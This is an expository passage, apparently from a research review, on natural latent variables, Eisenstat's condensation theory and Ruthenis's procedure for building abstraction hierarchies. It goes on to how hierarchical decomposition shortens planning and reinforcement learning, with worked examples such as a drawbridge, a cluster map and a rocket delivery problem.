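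Much of the work on approximate latents uses a weaker definition of redundancy, which doesn't require each part to nearly determine the latent. Suppose a mirror fogs and a person gets goosebumps at the same cold temperatures. Seeing the mirror doesn't reveal the exact temperature, but looking at the person's skin as well adds almost nothing. Temperature is then a **stochastic** natural latent, which requires I(X₁;X₂|Λ), I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) to all be small. A **deterministic** natural latent meets the stricter conditions used so far, which require each part to nearly determine it. In this example, whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror would qualify.

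Even the weaker errors cannot usually all be zero. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity that holds for any latent and any pair of parts:

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

For Ann and Bo, the two commuters in the original drawbridge example, the bridge's position shares 0.74 bits with their two arrival times taken together, and the arrival times share 0.32 bits with each other. Because the bridge is an exact mediator, the difference of 0.42 bits is the sum of the two redundancy errors, 0.21 bits for each commuter. In 1975 the information theorist Aaron Wyner worked out how simple an exact mediator can be in cases like this, and his result implies that no other exact mediator would have a smaller total error.

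More data does not necessarily remove the error. If Carol already has one long batch of flips, a second batch of the same length halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her about half a bit of new information however long the batches are. The same post calculates the best compromise between the three errors for pairs of quantities that jointly follow a bell curve. When the correlation is close to 1, no latent can make the largest error smaller than about 0.2 bits.

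This limits how closely two observers' concepts can match, though often only mildly. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.9999 share about 6 bits, so an error of 0.2 bits is small by comparison. At a correlation of 0.5 they share only about 0.2 bits, so a shared concept would be of little use.

### The deterministic-latents problem

Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give a stronger guarantee about translation. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one exists too. The claim is easy to prove when the errors are zero, because the possible observations then fall into separate blocks, and any stochastic latent consists of the block's label plus irrelevant noise. Dropping the noise leaves a deterministic latent.

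Four months later they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. One step replaced the original latent with a fresh random draw based on only one of the parts, which they believed could increase the errors only by a limited factor. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve it, and found cases where the increase had no limit. The translation theorem is unaffected because it concerns deterministic latents directly. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) showed that the step works for a different measure of error, but the original problem remained open.

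Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, then searched for counterexamples by computer. In the worst case they found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They also pointed out two simple deterministic latents that are always available. A constant has an error equal to the mutual information between the parts, and a copy of X₁ has an error of H(X₁|X₂). One of these is often close to the best possible, but they could not turn this into a general proof.

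In August 2026, Lorell's *Redux* solved the problem with a proof that language models helped to write and the proof checker Lean verified. For any two parts with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that, for every stochastic latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)]

where C is 1,771 regardless of what the parts are. Another contributor used GPT 5.6 to extend the result to any number of parts, with a bound that depends on the number.

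The theorem limits only the sum of the errors. One reader hoped for a version in which the deterministic latent would also have to be at least as good a mediator as the stochastic one, but Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. In the case of Ann and Bo, it is a latent that is blank except on a random 1% of mornings, when it reveals whether Ann is late. This latent explains 1% of the connection between them, and its redundancy errors add up to about 0.007 bits. A constant latent explains none of the connection, so it is a slightly worse mediator. Any other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits, about a hundred times as much. Making the stochastic latent blank more often increases this ratio without limit.

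Contributors have since reduced C to 96 and shown that it cannot be lower than about 1.95. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits. That guarantee is almost useless for a yes-or-no variable such as the position of a bridge. A constant of 2 would guarantee an error of at most 0.02 bits.

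## Building a hierarchy from shared information

A natural latent is a single summary of what several parts have in common, but most things share features at more than one level. Two dogs share features that a horse lacks, and all three share features that no rock has. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory called condensation, which allows a separate latent variable for every group of observations. It gives conditions under which two observers who organise their latents efficiently will arrive at matching hierarchies. *Research Reflections* describes the mathematics as an extension of Wentworth's work, although Eisenstat disagrees with some of Wentworth's philosophy.

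### Filing what observations share

Abram Demski explained the theory in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk. Clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. For example, notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations. If each explains them separately, a visitor who asks about both subjects gets the explanation twice. If the explanation is in a third notebook with both tags, the clerk fetches it only once.

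Suppose three letters arrive from one family, either all in English or all in French, with equal probability. Each letter independently says yes or no to an invitation, also with equal probability. A letter contains 2 bits, one for the language and one for the answer. Together, the three letters contain only 4 bits, because they share a language. The table shows how many bits a clerk must fetch under different filing systems.

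| Filing system | Letter 1 | Letters 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Each letter filed whole | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one file | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Language tagged with letters 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Language tagged with all three letters | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last system reaches the minimum for every question.

In general, condensation starts from some given variables X₁, …, Xₙ. For every non-empty set S of them there is a latent Λ(S), which contributes to exactly the variables in S. Most of these latents are usually constants, so they can be ignored. The latents that contribute to a variable must together determine it. The **conditioned score** for a question about a set of variables A is

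score(A) = Σ H(Λ(S) | all latents above S), summed over every S that overlaps A

where the latents above S are those whose sets contain all of S and more. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches everything above it, so the narrower notebook can rely on the broader ones.

The score is never less than the entropy of the variables in A. Any excess comes from two sources. One is uncertainty about the latents that remains even when the variables in A are known. The other is dependence between latents that the latents above them do not explain. A condensation is perfect if there is no excess for any set A, which requires that:

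- each Λ(S) can be worked out from any single variable in S;
- each Λ(S), given everything above it, is independent of all the other latents that are not below it.

### Why two perfect condensations agree

The bundle for a set S is the latent for S together with everything above it. The agreement theorem establishes that, in any two perfect condensations of the same variables, the bundles for S determine each other.

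Individual latents need not match. For a letter in French, one clerk might file the answer as "oui" and another as "yes". Either entry takes 1 bit to specify once the language is known, but only "oui" also reveals the language. The two clerks' entries contain the same information only when each is combined with the language file.

The theorem follows from the result that a mediator determines every redund. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation, and S contains variables 1, 2 and 3.

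1. Alice's bundle for S can be worked out from any one of the three variables.
2. Bob's latents for variable 1 determine that variable, so they also determine Alice's bundle. The same is true of his latents for variable 2.
3. These two collections of Bob's latents are independent given the latents they have in common. The common latents are therefore a mediator, and Alice's bundle is a redund, so the common latents determine her bundle.
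4. Repeating the argument with variable 3 leaves only the latents that contribute to all three variables, which are Bob's bundle for S.

Exchanging the names proves the other direction.

Natural latents are the case with a single shared level. We can tag a natural latent with all the parts, store each part's own record separately and leave every other latent empty. The score then exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors. In the drawbridge example, a question about the school's attendance record takes 0.04 more bits than necessary, because the record does not fully determine the bridge's position. If the natural latents are exact, the agreement theorem reduces to Wentworth and Lorell's result that any two of them determine each other, because no level is above the top one.

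### Thirty-six points in four clusters

Suppose a map shows 36 numbered points in four clusters of nine, and the clusters form two groups of two. For each new map, each group gets one of 256 large squares at random. Each cluster gets one of the 64 medium squares inside its group's square, and each point gets one of the 16 small squares inside its cluster's square. The positions change from map to map, but points 1 to 9 always form the first cluster, points 10 to 18 the second, and so on.

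Each large square contains 8 bits, each medium square 6 and each small square 4, so one point's position contains 18 bits. The whole map contains 2 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 36 × 4 = 184 bits.

A step-by-step sequence model generates each point from all the earlier ones, much as a language model generates words, so every random choice contributes to all later points. Some image generators instead turn one block of random numbers into a whole picture, which corresponds to a single latent. The cluster hierarchy has a latent for each group, cluster and point.

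| Model | First point | Last point | Last two points | All 36 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum possible | 18 | 18 | 22 | 184 |
| Every point separate | 18 | 18 | 36 | 648 |
| Sequence model | 18 | 184 | 184 | 184 |
| Single latent | 184 | 184 | 184 | 184 |
| Cluster hierarchy | 18 | 18 | 22 | 184 |

The sequence model is efficient only for questions about an unbroken run of points starting with the first, and the single-latent model only for questions about the whole map. Both describe the whole map in as few bits as the hierarchy does, so testing how well each model compresses or predicts complete maps could not distinguish the three models.

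Real clusters are less tidy than squares. Suppose they can be round, slanted left or slanted right, and all four clusters on a map have the same shape. The shape is then another latent, which contributes to all 36 points and contains 1.58 bits if the three shapes are equally likely. A single point reveals little about the shape, so a question about one point can take up to 1.58 bits more than it should. Condensation works best when one or a few observations are enough to work out the latents above them.

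One condensation can contain many natural latents. For the nine points in a cluster, the large and medium squares they share form a natural latent. For all 36 points together, the two large and four medium squares form a weaker kind. Given these six squares, the points are independent, and all six can be recovered from any 35 points but not from any single point.

### When the levels run together

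Few real systems allow a perfect condensation, so Eisenstat has also worked on a relaxed version. In *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), an "almost perfect" condensation has a limited number of latents, each of which may take many observations to work out. The latents may also depend slightly on one another in ways the hierarchy leaves out.

His example is a collection of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. Inferring a die's bias requires many sums. The biases then form an almost perfect condensation, provided that each die contributes to enough sums and no two dice contribute to nearly the same sums.

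Two observers' latents match one to one only if each observer's latents contribute to clearly different sets of observations, a condition Eisenstat calls being well separated. Without it, he expects a weaker result, in which a small number of one observer's latents determine each of the other's.

A random walk shows why the weaker result may be the best available. Suppose a walker moves one step left or right at random, 1,000 times. Given the walker's position at any step, the path before it is independent of the path after it, so an observer can divide the walk at any step and then subdivide the pieces. Alice might divide it at step 500, while Bob's divisions include steps 490 and 510. Alice's latent, the walker's position at step 500, contains about 5.5 bits. Knowing the positions at Bob's two steps leaves about 2.2 bits of uncertainty about it. The observers share a lot of information,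 but neither choice of levels is better.

An Ising model at its critical temperature presents a similar problem, because it has aligned regions of every size. Physicists can coarsen it in different ways, and Eisenstat would like to know how the resulting summaries are related. He expects similar problems in ordinary scenes. A tree's overall shape is easy to separate from the shape of a small branch, but if the branch makes up much of the tree, an observer can't work out the tree's shape without seeing the branch. The theory therefore supports agreement on levels mainly where there is a gap between scales. Simon's building example depends on a similar gap between fast and slow temperature changes.

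Demski raised a different objection, that the rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. If clerks could choose notebooks by the exact combination of questions, the most efficient system would have a separate prepared answer for every combination and no shared concepts. Counting storage as well as retrieval would make sharing worthwhile again. Condensation also ignores the work of computing an answer from the notebooks. A mind with limited memory that faces unpredictable questions probably has reasons to file shared information once, but the theorem assumes this instead of deriving it.

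### Ruthenis's procedure

Condensation evaluates a finished hierarchy but does not explain how to find one. In September 2025, Thane Ruthenis proposed a procedure for constructing a hierarchy in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*. It has four steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, define a new variable that contains everything all its members have in common.
2. If one subset lies inside another, remove from the smaller subset's variable anything that the larger one's already contains.
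3. Delete any variable that has nothing left in it.
4. Arrange the remaining variables so that those for larger subsets are above those for the smaller subsets inside them.

On the map, the nine points in a cluster have 14 bits in common, but all the points in the cluster's group share 8 of them. Step 2 therefore leaves 6 bits for the cluster. A pair of points from the same cluster shares only those 14 bits, so nothing is left for the pair and step 3 deletes its variable. The procedure ends with 42 variables: two for groups, four for clusters and 36 for points.

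The part of a concept that remains after step 2 may mean little on its own. In Ruthenis's example of a shop's stock list, "toy" sits below "product". Removing everything about products from the concept of a toy leaves only a correction, which makes sense once the product information is added back. Similarly, condensation's agreement theorem applies only to a latent combined with everything above it.

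The resulting hierarchy can have more levels in some places than in others. Ruthenis compared Earth, where cells form organisms and organisms form societies, with Mars, which has fewer levels. An observer therefore cannot move up one level everywhere by raising a single error tolerance.

One set of low-level parts can also make up several systems at once. In another of his examples, three of a city's residents work for a company and three belong to a political movement, with one person in both. Simon's strict nesting would place that person in only one of the two, but here the person can belong to both. The company and the movement may still hardly affect each other, but a shared member who connects them strongly can end their independence, as the lobby did in the heated building.

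To model a system, an observer needs only its ancestors, which are the variables above it in the hierarchy. *Research Agenda* gives the example of predicting how a geopolitical event will affect an acquaintance's job. We can model the economy, then the acquaintance's employer, then their position, without working out what happens to every other company. The political movement is also an ancestor of the person in both organisations, so a fully detailed model of the company's staff has to include the movement.

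Ruthenis argued that this kind of hierarchy is also the shortest lossless description of the world, so a sufficiently good compression process should discover it. The map example shows that this depends on how length is measured. The sequence model and the single latent also need only 184 bits per map, so the hierarchy can be shorter only if the length of the model itself counts. Ruthenis includes it by measuring the length of the whole description in a programming language such as Python.

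### Information held only by a group

Both theories have difficulty with information that no part has by itself. Suppose a hall has a switch at each end, and its lamp is on whenever the switches are in different positions. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, so only the two together reveal whether the lamp is on, as with the three bits in the earlier example. This is the exclusive-or case, and researchers call this kind of information **synergistic**.

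The switches and the lamp have no perfect condensation. No two of them share any information, so there is no shared latent to store. If we store all three separately, a question about all of them takes 3 bits to answer, when 2 would be enough. If we instead tag each switch's position with the lamp as well, a question about all three takes 2 bits, but so does a question about the lamp alone, which should take 1.

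Another observer who treated the first switch as the result of the second switch and the lamp would get an equally good score. The score therefore doesn't show that the lamp is the effect, though anyone could find this out by trying the switches.

To fix this, Ruthenis computes a synergistic variable for each subset before running the procedure. This variable contains as much information as possible about the subset as a whole, but none about any smaller part of it. For example, a grid of 10,000 pixels might always have eight neighbouring pixels lit somewhere. The shape they make is a fact about the whole picture, but knowing it barely helps to predict whether any particular pixel is lit. Ruthenis then adds the synergistic variables to the original ones and treats them all alike.

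This counts some information twice. Two independent switches contain 2 bits, but adding a variable for whether their positions differ makes the description 3 bits long. Ruthenis suggested that a full account should include the extra bit because it might describe what kind of system the parts belong to, though he admitted that this idea might be confused. One reader proposed either leaving synergy out and accepting an approximate hierarchy, as condensation does, or adding causal arrows from the switches to the lamp. Ruthenis thought synergy was too important a feature of reality to ignore, but he considered the arrows workable, if inelegant.

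A dog is a harder case when described in terms of its atoms. It is impossible to tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is not a redund over the atoms. It is also not synergistic information about all of them, because a head or a strand of DNA is enough to identify a dog. The number of atoms needed varies greatly, because a small volume containing DNA is far more informative than the same number of atoms scattered around the body.

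Ruthenis answers that "dog" is a natural latent over features such as the skull, the DNA and the bark, each of which is synergistic information about smaller parts. A head might still belong to a statue, so he argues that one feature is enough to identify a dog only for someone who already knows they are looking at an ordinary animal. That knowledge makes the features informative about one another, which allows a natural latent to exist.

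A reader suggested defining "dog" more simply as whatever can be worked out from every collection of atoms sufficient to identify a dog. Ruthenis agreed that something like this seemed more correct, as long as latents over larger collections contained information missing from the smaller ones. This definition avoids synergistic variables but still requires a way to find the right collections.

Ruthenis also noticed that his steps closely match partial information decomposition, an existing method that divides information into unique, shared and synergistic amounts. It calculates only the amounts, while he wants actual variables. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the information that several variables share. Another reader pointed to a recent result that seems to rule out any general version of the method in which no amount is negative.

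The lamp shows how a negative amount can arise. The lamp and the two switches each contain 1 bit, and no two of them share any information, so their contributions appear to add up to 3 bits. The total is only 2 bits, so some other amount in the sum would have to be −1, which can't be the entropy of any variable. The reader thought that decomposing entropy might be easier. Ruthenis expected the amounts to match his variables exactly in a world with exact abstractions, but that would have to hold for exclusive-or rules like the lamp's too, and these are common in computers.

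### The cost of finding the hierarchy

The map's hierarchy has 42 variables, but 36 points have about 69 billion non-empty subsets. A computer checking a million subsets per second would take 19 hours to check them all, or about 37,000 years if there were 60 points.

Accounting for synergy requires far more computation. The full procedure creates a variable for each of the 69 billion subsets and then examines every subset of that enlarged collection. The number of those subsets has about 21 billion digits. Ruthenis acknowledged that any practical version would need shortcuts for choosing which groups to try.

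On the map, points in the same cluster share 14 bits, points in different clusters of the same group share 8, and points in different groups share none, so comparing the 630 pairs of points is enough to recover the whole hierarchy. The same method finds nothing in the lamp and its switches, because every pair shares 0 bits. Cryptographic schemes can make the problem much harder. Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, for example, can divide a secret among 36 people so that any 18 of them can recover it, while any 17 learn nothing. Finding a hierarchy can therefore take little computation when pairs of parts reveal the structure, but there is no reason to expect a similar shortcut for synergistic information in general.

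One commenter objected that no algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Ruthenis replied that this limit applies to arbitrary data, whereas he was looking for a particular kind of structure that a search could exploit. He also argued that people's own world models seem to have this structure, and that brains build them with a reasonable amount of computation. This is good evidence that useful shortcuts exist, but weaker evidence that they would lead different minds to the same hierarchy, because people may share shortcuts that other minds lack.

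Another difficulty is that the parts of a system can change. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* uses the example of a glider, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Forty steps later, it occupies entirely different cells, so no fixed set of cells has the glider as its summary. Ruthenis therefore wants a program to recognise a known pattern wherever it appears. But doing this efficiently requires a library of known patterns, and building one requires many examples of the same pattern, already lined up for comparison. In September 2025 he had only preliminary ideas for how to start.

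## How decomposition shortens planning

A planner that knows how its problem divides can search each part separately. Suppose a goal takes twelve steps, with three options at each step. There are 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences. If the goal consists of three unrelated tasks of four steps each, there are only 3⁴ = 81 sequences for each task, or 243 in all.

The planner must also be able to tell when each task is complete. A thief facing three locks, each with a four-digit code and three possible digits per position, needs at most 243 attempts if each lock opens when its own code is right. If a single bolt moves only when all three codes are right, the thief may need as many as 531,441 attempts.

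Subgoals shorten planning in the same way within one long task. A driver who knows that a twelve-step route passes through one town at step four and another at step eight can plan three legs of four steps each.

These figures assume that a planner without subgoals would try every sequence, but few planners do. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, Knoblock (1990) tested abstraction on a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Abstraction reduced the amount of search exponentially for breadth-first search, which examines the whole space. The reduction was smaller for depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck, and depended on how much backtracking the puzzle required.

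### Planning by levels

In 1987, the computer scientist Richard Korf showed that a hierarchy of abstractions can reduce the amount of search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Suppose a planner divides a task into three steps, divides each of these into three smaller ones, and continues for six levels in total. The final plan has 3⁶ = 729 steps. If there are three options for each step, each division requires a search through 27 sequences. There are 364 divisions, so the planner examines 9,828 sequences. A direct search for a 729-step plan would have to examine about 10³⁴⁸.

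In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang explain that such calculations assume the gaps between the steps of an abstract plan are short, the planner can fill each gap without disturbing the others, and every abstract plan leads to a complete one. If two gaps interact, the planner has to search 3⁶ = 729 sequences instead of 2 × 27 = 54. If all the gaps interact, the planner gains nothing over searching directly.

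Earl Sacerdoti's program ABSTRIPS (1974) was an early planner of this kind. It described each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must be true before the action. Each precondition had a number indicating how critical it was. ABSTRIPS first made a plan that satisfied only the most critical preconditions, then added actions to satisfy the less critical ones.

*Factored Planning* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2006) gives an example that suits this method. A rocket has to carry two packages from E to M, and each flight uses a full tank of fuel. The planner can first ignore the rocket's position and fuel, and plan only to load both packages at E and unload them at M. The rocket has to be at M for the unloading, so the planner then adds a flight, and a refuelling stop if the tank is empty.

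Abstraction greatly shortened planning for Balin, a robot that wandered the corridors of Carnegie Mellon University. Nourbakhsh's *Using Abstraction to Interleave Planning and Execution* describes its tasks, which were to keep professors happy by singing to them, to chime every hour, and to fetch a virtual umbrella before entering corridors with pretend rain. Balin's world had four levels of description, ranging from over a billion states at the most detailed to 16 at the most abstract. At the second most detailed level, planning took 0.31 seconds with subgoals from the more abstract levels and more than six hours without them. At the most detailed level, it took about two seconds with subgoals and was impossible without them.

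Balin saved further time by planning only to the next subgoal, carrying out that plan, and then planning again. This is safe only if every abstract step has a workable detailed plan. Balin also had separate models for wet and dry conditions, because the umbrella's position doesn't matter until it rains.

### Keeping the abstract plan intact

Planning in levels saves little work if filling in the details undoes earlier decisions. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, gave the example of designing a house by planning the layout, then the framing, then the positions of fixtures and outlets. This order works only if choosing where to put an outlet never requires moving a wall.

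The general requirement, which Knoblock called **ordered monotonicity**, is that every way of filling in an abstract plan must leave the conditions established at the abstract level unchanged. He proved that this holds if every action has all its effects at the same level and its preconditions at that level or a lower one.

In the rocket problem, flying changes both the rocket's position and its fuel, so these belong on the same level. Loading changes a package's location and requires the rocket to be present, so package locations can go on a higher level. Flying and refuelling then can't move a package from where the abstract plan put it, unless the plan has already loaded it.

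These rules are so strict that they often put everything on one level. Knoblock therefore developed a version that considers only the actions and effects relevant to a particular goal. When a robot is moving boxes between rooms, doors are a detail if the robot can open them as it goes. But if the goal is to close a particular door, the robot may have to plan its whole route around that door. Knoblock's program, ALPINE, found a hierarchy for each problem in 0.3 to 4.5 seconds.

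Ordered monotonicity does not guarantee that an abstract plan can be completed. Suppose the rocket starts at E with a full tank, but fuel is available only at M's neighbour, which the rocket cannot reach. An abstract plan that delivers one package before loading the other fails, because the rocket is stranded at M after its first flight. The planner has to go back and find the plan that loads both packages first.

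### The cost of backtracking

A hierarchy has the **downward refinement property** if every abstract plan can be completed whenever the problem has a solution. The rocket problem has this property when fuel is available everywhere, but many problems do not.

To estimate the cost of failures, Bacchus and Yang supposed that each abstract plan has B possible versions at the next level down, and that each plan can be refined with probability p. If filling a gap takes k steps and the number of levels grows with the length of the plan, L, the expected cost is proportional to:

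- L, if p = 1 or p is below 1/B;
- L log L, if p = 1/B;
- L(pB)^(log_k L), if p is between 1/B and 1.

Here p is the probability that an abstract plan can be refined at the next level of detail. When p is very low, the planner meets many dead ends but recognises them quickly. When p is 1, it meets none. At intermediate values, it can develop a plan through several levels before discovering that the plan fails. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) describes this middle range as a phase boundary, where abstraction may bring no benefit.

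For the 729-step plan, with ten versions of each abstract plan and p = 0.5, the formulas give an expected search of about 5.5 million sequences instead of 9,828. This is too high even under their own assumptions, because the calculation gives a doomed plan the same 50% chance of surviving to the next level as any other plan. But if each of ten versions independently has a 50% chance of working, all ten fail only about once in a thousand times, so nearly every doomed plan fails immediately. Allowing for this reduces the expected search to about 20,000 sequences.

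Different versions of a plan often fail for the same reason, such as a house layout that leaves no room for stairs. A planner can then waste a lot of time trying them one after another. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a later planner, ABTWEAK, Bacchus and Yang found that abstraction made search more efficient only when most abstract plans could be refined. With hierarchies where this wasn't true, abstraction sometimes made the planner slower.

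### Easy plans that are far too long

Even a hierarchy without backtracking can lead to a bad plan. Suppose the rocket has to deliver ten packages, starts with a full tank and can refuel anywhere. If it loads all ten before unloading any, it needs 20 loading and unloading actions and one flight. If it delivers them one at a time, it needs the same 20 actions, 19 flights and 18 refuelling stops. The two plans look equally short at the level of packages, but the first has 21 actions and the second has 57.

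Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, constructed a much worse case. It amounts to a row of paired switches, all off at the start, and the goal is to turn on both switches in the last pair. The switches in the first pair always work. In every later pair, one switch works only while both switches in the previous pair are on, and the other works only while both are off.

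To plan efficiently, the planner starts with the last pair and turns on the switch that needs the previous pair to be off. It then turns on the previous pair by the same method, and finally the remaining switch. With 20 switches, this takes 20 actions. If the hierarchy reverses the order of the two switches, the planner has to turn the whole previous pair on and then off again, and the same happens at every earlier pair, for a total of 2,046 actions.

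Both hierarchies satisfy ordered monotonicity and downward refinement, and ALPINE could produce either. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that choosing the ordering that allows the shortest plan is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always finds it. An ordinary planner with a standard rule of thumb can solve the switch problem quickly. The two properties therefore preserve the work done at higher levels, but they do not show that this work was useful.

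### Planning the parts side by side

Factored planning divides a problem into parts at the same level and then fits their plans together. Brafman and Domshlak showed that the computation required depends on how densely the parts are connected and how often each has to change.

They represented the connections in a causal graph. An arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the second requires the first to have a particular value. A plain line joins two variables if a single action changes both. In the rocket problem, a line joins fuel to position, and an arrow runs from position to each package. The packages are not directly connected to each other.

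Their method lists every possible schedule of changes for each variable, starting with at most one change per variable. It then looks for a combination of schedules that agree wherever the graph has a connection. If there is none, it allows each variable one more change and tries again. The time this takes is at most of the order of

n(nδa)^(wδ + δ)

where n is the number of variables and a is the largest number of actions that affect any one of them. The local depth, δ, is the number of changes to the busiest variable, in the plan that keeps this number as low as possible. The tree-width, w, measures how far the graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and n − 1 for a graph in which every variable is connected to every other.

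With 100 packages, the rocket's plan has 201 actions, but no variable has to change more than twice. The graph is a tree, so w = 1 and δ = 2, and the exponent is 4 however many packages there are. If the rocket could carry only one package at a time, it would have to make 199 flights. The graph would be only slightly denser, but the exponent would be in the hundreds, which would make the guarantee useless even though the problem would still be easy.

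The rocket strongly influences the packages, since they can't go anywhere without it. They are still easy to plan separately because each needs to coordinate with it only twice. The difficulty of planning parts separately therefore depends on how often they must coordinate, which is not quite the same as how weakly they interact in Simon's sense. Two parts that exchange very little may still be hard to plan separately if they have to take turns hundreds of times.

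The best parts are sometimes groups of variables rather than single ones. Brafman and Domshlak proved that grouping closely connected variables, such as the rocket's fuel and position, never worsens the guarantee if the groups are chosen optimally, and usually improves it. Knowing how often each variable changes can help in choosing the groups.

Brafman and Domshlak compared their guarantee with that of a standard method that minimises the number of time steps, m, while allowing simultaneous actions. Factored planning scales better if wδ is less than both wm and n. It has no advantage when nearly everything is connected to everything else. They expected it to suit problems with many simple, fairly independent tasks, such as small experiments at different sites, but left practical tests to later work.

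### What a subtask can ignore

When actions have uncertain results, the planner needs a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. A policy specifies what to do in every state the planner might reach. Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities and may earn a reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives each subtask its own policy.

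A subtask can safely ignore a variable that affects neither the results of its actions nor the rewards during or after the subtask. A taxi on its way to a passenger can ignore the passenger's destination, because the destination doesn't change the pickup point. Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method uses this by separating the reward a subtask earns from the reward that follows it.

The difficulty comes when a subtask can end in more than one place. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* considers a robot that has to leave a room with two doors to reach a goal in the next room. Suppose the upper door is two steps away and the lower door three, but the goal is eight steps beyond the upper door and one beyond the lower. If the subtask is only to leave the room quickly, the robot takes the upper door and reaches the goal in ten steps, although the route through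 the lower door takes four.

A subtask for leaving a room needs information about the goal to choose the better door. If each room has 25 squares, a subtask that ignores the goal has 25 situations to learn about, while one that tracks the goal's exact position has 625. MAXQ, a hierarchical reinforcement learning method, uses subtasks that ignore the goal. Its policies are "recursively optimal", meaning that each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, but the overall policy may be worse than the best one the hierarchy allows.

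Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) found in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* that this choice is often avoidable. The parent task passes down a value for each way the subtask could end, and the subtask takes these values into account. In the example, the robot needs only two numbers, one for each door, which summarise everything about the next room that matters to its decision. In general, the values need to depend only on variables that matter to the parent task and that the subtask affects. If the robot will need its battery later, for instance, the values must depend on how much charge it has left, but they need not depend on the colour of the walls.

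### Repeated parts and few exits

Decomposition saves even more when the same subproblem recurs. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) analyses decision problems whose states divide into blocks. Two blocks are equivalent under its definition, as *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains it, if their states can be matched one to one so that actions inside them have the same probabilities and rewards. The important quantities are the size of the largest block, the number of kinds of block, and the number of exit states, which are the states an agent can enter on leaving a block.

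Suppose a building has 100 identical rooms of 25 squares each. A robot that knows the rooms are identical has to learn how its actions work on only 25 squares instead of 2,500. If each room has two doors, the robot can work out the best route to each door once, reuse those routes in every room, and plan its journey from door to door. If the rooms had no walls, it could leave each one for any of 20 neighbouring squares. The repetition would still reduce how much it had to learn, but planning from exit to exit would save much less work.

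People seem to look for such divisions in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones through a maze, where solutions can take over 600 moves. *Reducing Planning Complexity with Topological Abstraction* (Botea, 2003) notes that human players think of the maze as rooms joined by tunnels, and describes a planning method that divides the maze the same way. Every abstract plan the method accepts can be expanded into a detailed one, though not necessarily the shortest.

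Knowing the right hierarchy in advance can save a learner an exponential amount of practice. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a family of tasks in which a learner without the hierarchy must lose an amount of reward proportional to 2^(W/2), where W is the length of a subtask. For W = 20, that factor is 1,024. A learner with the hierarchy avoids this loss because it needs to make high-level decisions at only two moments. But the paper also gives examples of tasks that seem to fit a hierarchy, yet a learner that relies on it must lose a large share of the possible reward.

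An agent learning the high-level policy and the subtasks at the same time faces a further problem, because the results of its high-level choices change as it gets better at the subtasks. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that make this manageable. First, any subtask policy that earns nearly the best reward must also end in nearly the same states as the best subtask policy, with nearly the same probabilities. Second, it must earn nearly as much reward towards the overall task as the best subtask policy does.

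A subtask of leaving a room by either door violates the first condition if both doors earn the same reward. Two equally good policies could leave the robot in different places, so the high-level policy would have no consistent outcome to learn from. Defining the subtask as leaving by a particular door avoids this problem.

Under these conditions, Jonsson and colleagues proved an upper limit on the practice their algorithm needs that does not depend on the number of high-level states, such as rooms. When the only reward is for reaching a goal, this limit is lower than the one for a comparable algorithm without a hierarchy by a factor equal to the number of high-level states, so with 100 rooms it is a hundredth as high. The result assumes that actions work the same way in every room and that the agent already knows how the problem divides. The algorithm finds a policy close to the best one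 the hierarchy allows, which is usually not the best policy overall.

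## Whether a planner inherits the structure of its world model

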